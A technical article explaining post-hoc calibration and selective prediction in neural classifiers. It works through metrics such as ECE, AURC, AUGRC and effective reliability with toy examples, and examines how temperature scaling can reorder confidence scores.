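# Post-hoc calibration and selective prediction in neural classifiers

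## What calibration and abstention each ask of a confidence score

A neural classifier is a trained network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into a fixed list of classes. It gives each answer a confidence score, which people use in two ways. One is to read the score as a probability, in which case nine in ten diagnoses scored 0.9 should be right. Post-hoc calibration adjusts the scores after training to make them trustworthy probabilities. The other use is selective prediction, in which the classifier answers when the score is high and abstains when it is low, leaving the input to a person or another system.

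Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that better calibration mostly does not improve abstention, although practitioners often assume it does. The definitions of calibration and abstention show why.

### From logits to a confidence score

For an input x and K possible classes, the last layer of the network outputs K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, one per class. These are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

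p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The network predicts the class with the largest p_k, which also has the largest logit. That largest p_k is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual confidence score. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts class 1 with an MSP of 0.67.

Softmax outputs look like probabilities because the formula forces them to be positive and to sum to 1. The formula does not guarantee that two thirds of the predictions with an MSP of 0.67 are correct. Checking that requires labelled examples.

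### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a pair: a classifier h and a confidence score g, used with a threshold τ. If g(x) is at least τ, the system outputs h(x). Otherwise it abstains. Two quantities describe how it performs on inputs X with true labels Y:

coverage = P( g(X) ≥ τ )

selective risk = P( h(X) ≠ Y | g(X) ≥ τ )

Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold τ lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the score tends to be higher for correct answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as τ varies, and researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve.

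*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used the MSP to filter the answers of VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the network answered every test image, its error rate was about 6.5%. When it answered 96% of them, its error rate on the images it answered was 4.9%. At 85% the rate fell to 1.5%, and at 79% it fell to 0.9%, about a seventh of the original rate.

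### Calibration and the expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level t,

P( correct | confidence = t ) = t

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. This condition concerns only the top class. A stricter one requires the probabilities of all K classes to match the observed frequencies. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses the top-class condition because it is more practical. Most work on abstention also uses it.

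Nobody can check the equation exactly, because confidence is a continuous number and hardly any two predictions share the same t. The standard workaround sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and compares averages. If bin b holds n_b predictions, with accuracy acc_b and average confidence conf_b, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | acc_b − conf_b |

Guo and colleagues credit this measure to Naeini and colleagues (2015). Here is a made-up case with 100 predictions in three bins:

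| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| above 0.9 | 50 | 0.96 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins, where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident in the lowest. Over all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 0.805 and the accuracy is 0.75. The difference is 0.055, less than the ECE, because the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two. The absolute value in the formula prevents this cancellation between bins, but errors can still cancel within a bin.

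The choice of bins affects the measured ECE. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Minderer and colleagues also warn that estimators of ECE can be strongly biased. Small differences between ECE values from different papers therefore mean little.

### Why neither property brings the other

A model that is right on 80% of inputs and assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because its accuracy matches its only confidence level. But that score is useless for abstention because it is the same for right and wrong answers. A threshold of 0.8 or lower accepts every input, and a higher one rejects them all. An operator who wanted to answer only half the inputs would have to choose them at random, and about 20% of those answers would still be wrong. The risk-coverage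 curve is therefore flat. If the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the same classifier could answer 80% of inputs without error.

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) make the same point for two-class problems in *Calibrated Selective Classification*. A model that outputs the overall rate of positive cases for every input is calibrated but can still be a poor predictor.

The opposite case starts with a two-class model that is well calibrated and whose scores separate easy inputs from hard ones. Its confidence in the predicted class always lies between 0.5 and 1. Replacing each confidence s with 0.5 + (s − 0.5)/10 squeezes the scores towards 0.5, so 0.99 becomes 0.549, 0.90 becomes 0.540 and 0.60 becomes 0.510. The predicted classes and the order of the inputs stay the same. An operator who used to accept everything from 0.90 upwards can set the threshold at 0.540 and accept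 the same inputs, with the same errors. But predictions that are right 99% of the time now carry a confidence of 0.549. If the average confidence was 0.85 before the squeeze, the ECE rises from zero to 0.315.

The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, while calibration depends on their values. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores therefore leaves the curve unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv adopted the MSP despite doubts about reading it as a probability, noting that abstention only requires a score to rank predictions coherently. Rabanser and Papernot point out that, at any given coverage, an order-preserving correction accepts the same inputs as the uncorrected score, so selective accuracy cannot change.

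Temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one number T, fitted on held-out data) can change which of two inputs has the higher MSP only when there are three or more classes, which is why the example used two. Rabanser and Papernot describe the resulting gains in abstention as real but small.

The scores' values still matter in practice, in at least two ways. First, the threshold has to change when the scores do. An operator who leaves it at 0.90 will get no answers from the squeezed model. Second, a person sometimes acts on the number itself. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient whose true chance of developing lung cancer is 30%. A selective classifier that predicts "no cancer" will probably be counted as correct, but a doctor who knew the figure was 30% might treat the patient quite differently.

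The true probability that the classifier is right on each input would serve as a score for both calibration and abstention. It is calibrated, and it ranks inputs as well as is possible from the input alone. Calibration is a much weaker condition because it averages over all inputs that share a score. For example, a model that gives every input a score of 0.8 is calibrated even if it is certain to be right on half of them and has only a 60% chance of being right on each of the others.

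In real models, as in toy examples, confidence scores can rank predictions well even when their values are wrong. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) covers seven released networks that build three-dimensional scenes from images and attach a confidence to every pixel. In all seven, confidence ranked the errors within each image sensibly. But the models were overconfident wherever the data allowed a check, especially where their confidence was highest. A correction with two constants per model and dataset removed most of the overconfidence without changing the ranking. These networks estimate geometry rather than choose between classes, so the result applies to classifiers only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

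### Where the two ideas came from

Abstention is the older idea in machine classification. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, let a character-reading machine reject an input under a rule that weighed the penalty for an error against the penalty for a rejection. The annotated bibliography VisionBib, in its section *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, lists this as the first appearance of rejection in classification. Researchers applied the idea to neural networks well before the deep learning era. Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, compared two ways of rejecting characters on a system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

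The current vocabulary dates from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which adopted the name "selective classification" and described its central problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied that framing to deep networks. They left the trained network unchanged and chose only the threshold, ranking predictions by the MSP, which they called "softmax response" and described as long-standing folklore. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, their method held the error rate to 2% while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five. They preferred a target error rate to Chow's costs because costs are often hard to state, as with the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot.

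Research on calibration developed around forecasting, and Fisch and colleagues trace it back to Brier in 1950. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that good calibration could no longer be assumed, by comparing two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

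Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a network for putting a low probability on the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident, and training pushes it to do so. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss got worse, as the network learned to classify better at the expense of its probabilities. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did those trained with batch normalisation (a technique that steadies training) or weaker penalties on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that any of these factors caused the worse calibration.

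### Whether newer networks are still overconfident

Guo and colleagues' 2017 findings suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 180 image models from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Vision Transformers (ViT), MLP-Mixer and BiT, then among the best image classifiers, were accurate and well calibrated. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had reported, but they were also more accurate. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect. For one BiT model, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 0.018 and 0.019 as the data grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

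*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) later tested six networks on ImageNet and found that the three most recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were instead systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Fitting a single temperature reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, so much of its error was uniform underconfidence. The pattern did not hold on four medical image datasets, where both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers. Hekler and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and augmentation, so the cause of the underconfidence remains unclear.

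Work from 2026 suggests that calibration depends more on how a model was trained than on when. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models are better calibrated early in training and become overconfident as it continues, which fits the 2017 explanation well. Its tests include ResNet, ViT and the language models Llama and Qwen. The kind of label also matters. *UniJev* (2026) studied decision models that take several kinds of input and found that nine-billion-parameter models trained on hard labels (one right answer, all others wrong) were overconfident on every kind of input. Those trained on soft labels, which spread some probability over the alternatives, were underconfident overall.

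Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can also depend on whether it was tuned on the classes it is predicting. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that vision-language classifiers adapted by prompt tuning, which adjusts the text input rather than the whole network, are underconfident on the classes used in tuning and overconfident on new ones. For models that write out their answers, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier reports of persistent overconfidence in GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, both long since superseded. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of five large pretrained models for time series, found no systematic overconfidence or underconfidence.

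Abstention does not suffer if a model's confidence is too high or too low in the same way on all inputs, because the predictions keep their order. Problems arise when the error differs between groups of inputs. In *UniJev*, about half of the soft-label model's image predictions had a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, and nearly all of these were right. Few of its text predictions had a confidence above 0.95, and only 70% of those were right. A single threshold of 0.95 would accept those text predictions and reject the more accurate image predictions below it. No order-preserving correction applied to all the scores together can fix this, but separate corrections for text and images might.

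## Measuring how well a classifier abstains

How well a classifier abstains depends on how its confidence score ranks correct and incorrect predictions. Researchers measure this ranking with several metrics, and the choice of metric can change which score looks better.

### Drawing the curve from a labelled test set

To draw a risk-coverage curve, run the classifier on labelled examples that played no part in its training. Sort the predictions from most to least confident and mark each as right or wrong. Then accept the top prediction, the top two, the top three and so on, and record the error rate each time. With N predictions, let e_i be 1 if the i-th most confident one is wrong and 0 if it is right. After accepting k predictions, the selective risk is

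R_k = (e_1 + … + e_k) / k

The curve plots R_k against the coverage k/N. Its right-hand end, where the classifier answers everything, is the ordinary error rate.

Suppose a classifier gets two of ten predictions wrong, and two confidence scores rank the predictions differently, with rank 1 the most confident. Score A puts the errors at ranks 3 and 8, and score B puts them at ranks 1 and 10.

| Predictions accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
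|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with score A | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Risk with score B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

As coverage grows, the risk jumps with each error and falls gradually with each correct answer. A large test set smooths out most of the jumps, but a real curve can still have an odd shape. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) plots the curves of three ImageNet classifiers, with the MSP as the score. Two vision transformers reached a 2% error rate, ViT-L/16 while answering 61.9% of the images and ViT-B/32 while answering 36.2%. EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never fell below 5%, and at low coverage it rose as the model answered fewer images.

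The order of predictions with tied scores is arbitrary but changes the curve, so an evaluation needs a rule for handling ties. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which compares confidence scores for image classification, uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group.

### The area under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the risks:

AURC = (R_1 + … + R_N) / N

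The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all coverage levels with equal weight. Lower is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes, in a study of identifying molecules, that rejecting inputs at random leaves the error rate among answered inputs equal to the overall error rate at every coverage level. A random score therefore has an expected AURC of 0.2 here. Score A, at 0.177, is slightly better than this baseline, and score B, at 0.303, is much worse.

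*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) computes the area differently, joining the points with straight lines and dividing by the width of the coverage range, which runs from 1/N to 1. On the ten predictions, this gives 0.185 and 0.270. The same study splits its data into five folds and fits a separate temperature on each. It warns that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs, because pooling mixes confidence values from different temperatures. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual estimate is also biased in small samples, although it converges to the true value as the test set grows. AURC values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same data and the same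 formula.

### Separating good ranking from high accuracy

A classifier that makes fewer mistakes has a lower risk at full coverage, and usually at other coverages too, so its AURC tends to be lower even if its confidence score is useless. Cattelan and Silva's example is an AURC of 0.05, which could come from a perfect confidence score on one classifier and a random score on another. The arithmetic is easy to check. On a large test set, a classifier with error rate r and a perfect ordering has

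AURC* = r + (1 − r) · ln(1 − r)

For r = 0.30 this is about 0.05. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time and ranks its predictions at random has about the same AURC, even though the classifier with 30% error ranks all its correct predictions above its wrong ones.

Excess AURC (E-AURC), which Cattelan and Silva credit to Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2019), subtracts the area that a perfect ordering of the same predictions would give:

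E-AURC = AURC − AURC*

A perfect ordering of the ten predictions puts the errors at ranks 9 and 10, which gives an AURC* of 0.031. Subtracting this leaves an excess of 0.145 for score A and 0.272 for score B. A perfect score always has zero excess, but the excess of a random score still depends on the classifier's error rate. It is about 0.049 for the classifier with 5% errors and 0.250 for the one with 30%, so the random score on the more accurate classifier looks five times better even though neither is informative.

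Cattelan and Silva's normalised AURC (NAURC) fixes the other end as well, by dividing by the excess of a random score:

NAURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (r − AURC*)

With NAURC, a perfect ordering always scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average, whatever the classifier's accuracy. Score A has an NAURC of 0.86 and score B has 1.61. For any one classifier, NAURC is AURC on a different scale, so both measures give the same ranking of its confidence scores.

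The AUROC for detecting errors also removes the effect of accuracy, but it compares pairs of predictions instead of using the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for a random one. The example has eight right predictions and two wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs. Under score A, two right predictions outrank the error at rank 3 and six outrank the error at rank 8, so the AUROC is 8/16, or 0.5. Under score B, no right prediction outranks the error at rank 1 and all eight outrank the error at rank 10, so the AUROC is also 0.5.

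The two scores are equally uninformative by this measure, although their AURCs are far apart. Cattelan and Silva therefore object to tuning a confidence score on AUROC, since that may optimise something other than selective risk. AUROC alone is also not enough to choose between classifiers, because it does not measure how many errors they make.

### How much a confident error should count

The disagreement between AURC and AUROC comes from how AURC treats errors at different ranks. An error at rank t raises the risk at every k from t upwards, by 1/k each time. Its contribution to AURC is

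(1/N) · (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

With ten predictions, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010, so Score B's most confident prediction accounts for nearly all of its AURC of 0.303.

Zhou and colleagues derive the equivalent for a whole population. AURC is a weighted average of the errors, where each error has weight −ln(1 − G) and G is the share of inputs with confidence no higher than that error's. The weights average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on confident errors. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile has 4.6, and the weight has no upper limit. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) points out that this weighting resembles that of the inverse focal loss, a training loss that also emphasises examples on which the network is confident.

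Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is a mistake. They accept selective risk as the right quantity at a fixed threshold but object to averaging it over thresholds. Selective risk leaves the rejected inputs out of its denominator, so when coverage is tiny, one error among a handful of answers can dominate. They would rather know how likely any incoming input is to end as an undetected error. Their generalised risk divides the number of accepted errors by all N inputs, and averaging it over thresholds gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC):

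AUGRC = (1/N) · Σ_k (errors among the top k) / N

An error at rank t now contributes (N − t + 1)/N², which falls in equal steps from 0.10 at rank 1 to 0.01 at rank 10. Score A's errors contribute 0.08 + 0.03 and score B's contribute 0.10 + 0.01, so both scores have an AUGRC of 0.11. In a large test set, an error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts about twice as much as one at the median, compared with nearly seven times as much in AURC.

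For large test sets Traub and colleagues also derive a formula that links AUGRC to accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ · (1 − acc)²

AUGRC equals the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. With an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.5, the formula gives 0.10. The value above was 0.11 because it averaged over only ten thresholds, and the difference vanishes as N grows. The formula also shows that AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed.

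AURC does not have this property. In a third case, a classifier makes three errors in ten, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Its accuracy is 0.7 and its AUROC is 0.43, both worse than score B's 0.8 and 0.5. Yet its AURC is 0.259, which is lower, and therefore better, than score B's 0.303. Its AUGRC is 0.18, which is worse than score B's 0.11.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10, they compared a score from DeepGamblers, a training method with a built-in option to abstain, with one based on dropout, which averages several randomly thinned copies of a network. The DeepGamblers system had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the dropout score had the better AURC. Four confident mistakes, out of 446 total, produced the first four peaks of the DeepGamblers risk curve. The images behind both systems' most confident mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled. In a comparison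 of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five datasets.

This is good evidence that the choice of metric matters and that a few bad labels can swing AURC, but it does not settle whether AURC's heavy weighting of high-confidence errors is wrong. An operator who wants a classifier to handle only its safest cases cares about exactly those errors. With score A, that operator can accept two answers and get both right, whereas with score B the most confident answer is wrong and no threshold gives an error rate below 11%. The two scores have the same AUGRC because score B does better at high coverage, which offsets its worse results at low coverage.

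AURC is therefore the more useful summary when the system will run at low coverage, provided someone has checked the most confident errors for wrong labels. AUGRC is better for general comparisons between methods because a few images are less likely to determine the result, but it still depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure ranking alone. Traub and colleagues' objection to AURC also applies to NAURC, which weights the errors in the same proportions.

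### When curves cross

Score A has the lower risk when the classifier accepts one or two predictions, score B has the lower risk when it accepts eight or nine, and they tie in between. When two curves cross like this, no single area can determine which score is better, because the answer depends on the operating point, which someone has to choose. Cattelan and Silva make this point about AURC, and it also holds for AUGRC.

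One way to do this is to state a tolerable error rate, R. Coverage at risk (C@R) is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within R. With R at 5%, the classifier can answer two of the ten inputs using score A and none using score B. With R at 15%, it can answer seven using score A and nine using score B.

C@R is the largest coverage that meets the risk limit, but on a small test set the risk at lower coverage can still exceed that limit. At a limit of 20%, score A's C@R is the full ten inputs, even though its risk is above 20% when it answers eight or nine. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) computes the maximum coverage from the evaluation labels, so that the comparison depends only on the confidence scores. An operator has no such labels and must set the threshold on held-out data, so the actual error rate may miss the target.

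The other way is to state what an error costs. Whitehead and colleagues call their version effective reliability. In its simplest form a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, an abstention counts as 0, and the measure is the average over all inputs:

Φ_c = (right answers − c · wrong answers) / N

Their task also gives partial credit for partly right answers and applies the penalty only to entirely wrong ones. Φ_c reaches its maximum, the classifier's accuracy, when the classifier abstains exactly where it would be wrong. They report results for penalties of 1, 10 and 100, choosing the threshold on separate validation data.

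If we choose the best threshold for each score on the ten predictions themselves, score B gives higher reliability when the error penalty c is small. At c = 1, the classifier does best with score B by answering nine inputs, for a reliability of 0.7, and with score A by answering all ten, for 0.6. At c = 10, it does best with score A by answering the two safest inputs, for 0.2, and with score B by answering none, for 0. The two scores give equal reliability at c = 6.

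| Measure | What it tells an operator | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | Error rate among answers, averaged over all coverages | 0.177 | 0.303 |
| E-AURC | How far AURC lies above that of a perfect ordering | 0.145 | 0.272 |
| NAURC | The same distance, with a random ordering at 1 | 0.86 | 1.61 |
| AUROC | How often a right answer outranks a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUGRC | Share of all inputs that become accepted errors, averaged over all coverages | 0.11 | 0.11 |
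| C@5% | How much the system can answer with at most 5% errors | 0.2 | 0 |
| C@15% | How much it can answer with at most 15% errors | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Φ_1 | Average score when an error costs 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Φ_10 | Average score when an error costs 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

As defined here, every measure in the table counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose that one of score A's errors is a missed cancer and the other is a false alarm. Swapping their ranks changes nothing in the table, but it matters greatly whether the missed cancer is at rank 3 or rank 8. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves more generally that two systems with the same sequence of right and wrong answers have the same AURC, even if one makes its more harmful mistakes with more confidence. AURC can even be better for the system that does more harm. Effective reliability is the easiest of these measures to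 fix, because c can be set separately for each type of error.

### The distance from a perfect ordering

The metrics measure how well a score does but do not explain why it falls short. Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 analysis tries to do that, starting from the best curve a classifier could have. If a classifier has accuracy a when it answers everything, a perfect ordering accepts all the right answers before any wrong one. The selective accuracy at coverage c is then

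best(c) = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

This is the perfect-ordering bound. With an accuracy of 0.8, for example, a classifier that answers 90% of inputs can reach a selective accuracy of at most 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. The selective classification gap is the shortfall from the bound:

Δ(c) = best(c) − (actual selective accuracy at coverage c)

For score A at 30% coverage, the gap is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Rabanser and Papernot note that averaging the gap over all coverages gives E-AURC.

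On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, small networks had larger gaps than big ones, which the paper attributes to limited capacity. But E-AURC tends to grow with the error rate even when two confidence scores are equally uninformative, so part of the difference may only reflect that small networks make more mistakes.

The bound also cannot be reached on most real problems, because it assumes a score that can identify which individual answers are wrong. If every input has an 80% chance of a right answer, no score computed from the input can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the gap at 50% coverage stays at 0.2 whichever score is used.

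The ranking term isolates the part of the gap that a better score could remove. Let η_h(x) be the true probability that classifier h is right on input x. Let A_c be the inputs that the system accepts at coverage c, and A*_c the same share of inputs with the highest values of η_h. Then

ε_rank(c) = E[ η_h(X) | X in A*_c ] − E[ η_h(X) | X in A_c ]

The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. Suppose the inputs fall into four equal groups, on which the classifier is right 99%, 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. At 50% coverage, the best choice is to accept the top two groups, which gives an accuracy of 0.945. If the classifier uses a confidence score that leads it to accept the 70% group instead of the 90% group, its accuracy is 0.845, so the ranking term is 0.10. The bound at this coverage is 1, so the whole gap is 0.155. No other confidence score would remove the remaining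 0.055.

The term is hard to measure because we can't observe η_h directly when each input has a single label. Rabanser and Papernot suggest an indirect test, which is to train a second model to predict whether the classifier is right on each input. If that model predicts mistakes better than the confidence score does, the ranking could still be improved.

Their full result is an upper bound on the gap, with added terms for label noise, limited capacity and several practical imperfections. The capacity term, which they call approximation error, does not isolate model capacity as written. For a problem with classes 0 and 1, let η(x) be the true probability of class 1 and η_h(x) the probability that the network's prediction is correct. The term is the average of |η_h(x) − η(x)| over accepted inputs. When the network predicts class 1, η_h equals η and the difference is zero, even if class 1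 is almost certainly wrong. When it predicts class 0, η_h equals 1 − η, so the difference is 0.98 for a prediction that is right 99% of the time.

The error also makes the bound false. Suppose the true probability of class 1 is 0.3 for every input and a classifier always predicts class 1. At 30% coverage the gap is 0.7, but the label-noise term is 0.3 and the other two terms are zero.

Replacing the difference with max(η, 1 − η) − η_h fixes the inequality, because this quantity is zero exactly when the network picks the likelier class. Adding the ranking term still counts some errors twice, because label noise and the corrected capacity term already add up to the whole selective risk over the accepted inputs. Averaging those two terms over A*_c instead removes the overlap, and the three terms then add up exactly to the gap for any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy. In the example with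 four groups, they are the 0.055 and the 0.10.

None of this affects the ranking term, which stands on its own definition. The other terms are more useful as a checklist than as a budget:

| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | What Rabanser and Papernot suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The input does not determine the label | Collect several labels per input; correct wrong ones |
| Limited capacity | The network misses the likelier class | Larger or pretrained networks |
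| Finite test set | The measured gap varies by chance, roughly as 1/√n for n examples | More held-out data; confidence intervals |
| Incomplete optimisation | Training stops short of the best fit | Better learning-rate schedules; averaged checkpoints |
| Distribution shift | The data in use differ from the training data | Tests for shift; reweighting; adaptation |
| Threshold noise | Coverage misses its target c by about √(c(1 − c)/m), with m held-out examples | Resample the data to see how far the threshold moves |
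| Tied scores | The system picks at random among tied inputs | Higher numerical precision; no binning of scores |

If the threshold is chosen on 1,000 held-out examples for a target coverage of 80%, threshold noise will typically make the coverage in use differ from the target by about 1.3 percentage points. With 100 examples, the difference will typically be about 4 points.

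## How post-hoc calibration works and when it reorders predictions

Post-hoc calibration methods need only a trained network's outputs and some held-out data, so they work on any classifier. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of these methods in *CalArena*. Five of them cover the main ideas: temperature scaling, vector scaling, Dirichlet scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning.

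A correction matters for abstention when it changes the order of the confidence scores. Some corrections also change which class the network predicts, and therefore which errors it makes.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence, which corrects an overconfident network. A temperature below 1 does the opposite and corrects an underconfident one. The largest logit stays the largest in both cases, so the predicted class never changes.

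The usual way to choose T is to minimise the negative log-likelihood on n held-out examples with true classes y_i:

L(T) = −(1/n) · Σ_i log p_{y_i}(T)

At the best T, the derivative of the loss is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average expected logit under the network's probabilities, Σ_k p_k(T) · z_k. The loss is convex in 1/T, so a one-dimensional search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

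A two-class network whose logits differ by 4 on every input always has a confidence of 0.982. If it is right on only 90% of the held-out examples, the best temperature solves 1/(1 + exp(−4/T)) = 0.9, which gives T = 4/ln 9 = 1.82. This lowers the confidence to 0.90 and the ECE from 0.082 to zero. Real networks produce many different logit gaps but have only one T to fit them, so some error usually remains. Even so, *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) calls temperature scaling a preferred method because it consistently calibrates the top class well.

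Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, point out that when a prediction is wrong, minimizing the negative log-likelihood raises the probability of the true class and lowers the confidence only indirectly. They instead fit the confidence s to whether the prediction is correct, using a loss of −log s for a right prediction and −log(1 − s) for a wrong one. On ImageNet, this change reduced the average ECE of four temperature-scaled ResNets from 0.0265 to 0.0189.

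The measured improvement in ECE doesn't depend on the paper's explanation, which is that the new loss responds more strongly than the original to wrong predictions whenever s is above 0.5. That explanation can't be true in general, because the two losses are identical with two classes, and with more classes the original responds more strongly if the true class has a very low logit.

Cattelan and Silva choose the temperature T that minimises AURC on the held-out data, which optimises abstention directly. This temperature need not calibrate the model's confidence. In a two-class problem, every T gives the same AURC, so this criterion does not determine T.

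### When a temperature changes the order

Let d_j be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_top/T) gives the top probability:

MSP(T) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j/T))

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. The confidence is high when the sum is small.

With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits and T is the temperature. A larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so changing T cannot reorder the inputs. The same is true of a network with a separate sigmoid output for each label, because each output, 1/(1 + exp(−z/T)), increases with its own logit z at every temperature.

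With three or more classes, several gaps contribute to the sum and T changes how much each one counts. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

| | Logits | Gaps | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −2, −3, −3 | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second input | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At T = 1 the second input has the lower confidence because it has a close rival, only 0.1 below the top logit. At T = 3 the close rival matters less and the distance to the third class matters more, so the second input overtakes the first. The two confidences are equal where

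2 · exp(−1/T) = exp(−0.1/T) + exp(−3/T)

which happens at T ≈ 1.72. Below that temperature the first input ranks higher, and above it the second does, however large T becomes.

The two extremes explain the pattern. As T approaches 0, the term with the smallest gap dwarfs all the others, and the order approaches a ranking by the margin between the top two logits. As T grows, exp(−d/T) approaches 1 − d/T, and the confidence becomes approximately

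1/K + (z_top − z_mean) / (K · T)

so the order approaches a ranking by the top logit minus the mean logit. The first input has the larger margin, 1 against 0.1. The second has the larger distance from the mean, 1.03 against 0.67.

For three classes, this gives an exact rule. Leaving ties aside, two inputs swap order at exactly one temperature if the margin and the distance from the mean rank them differently, and never swap if the two rankings agree. The rankings can differ only if one input's gaps lie outside the other's, as 0.1 and 3 lie outside 1 and 1. Descartes' rule of signs for sums of exponentials then allows only one crossing at a positive temperature.

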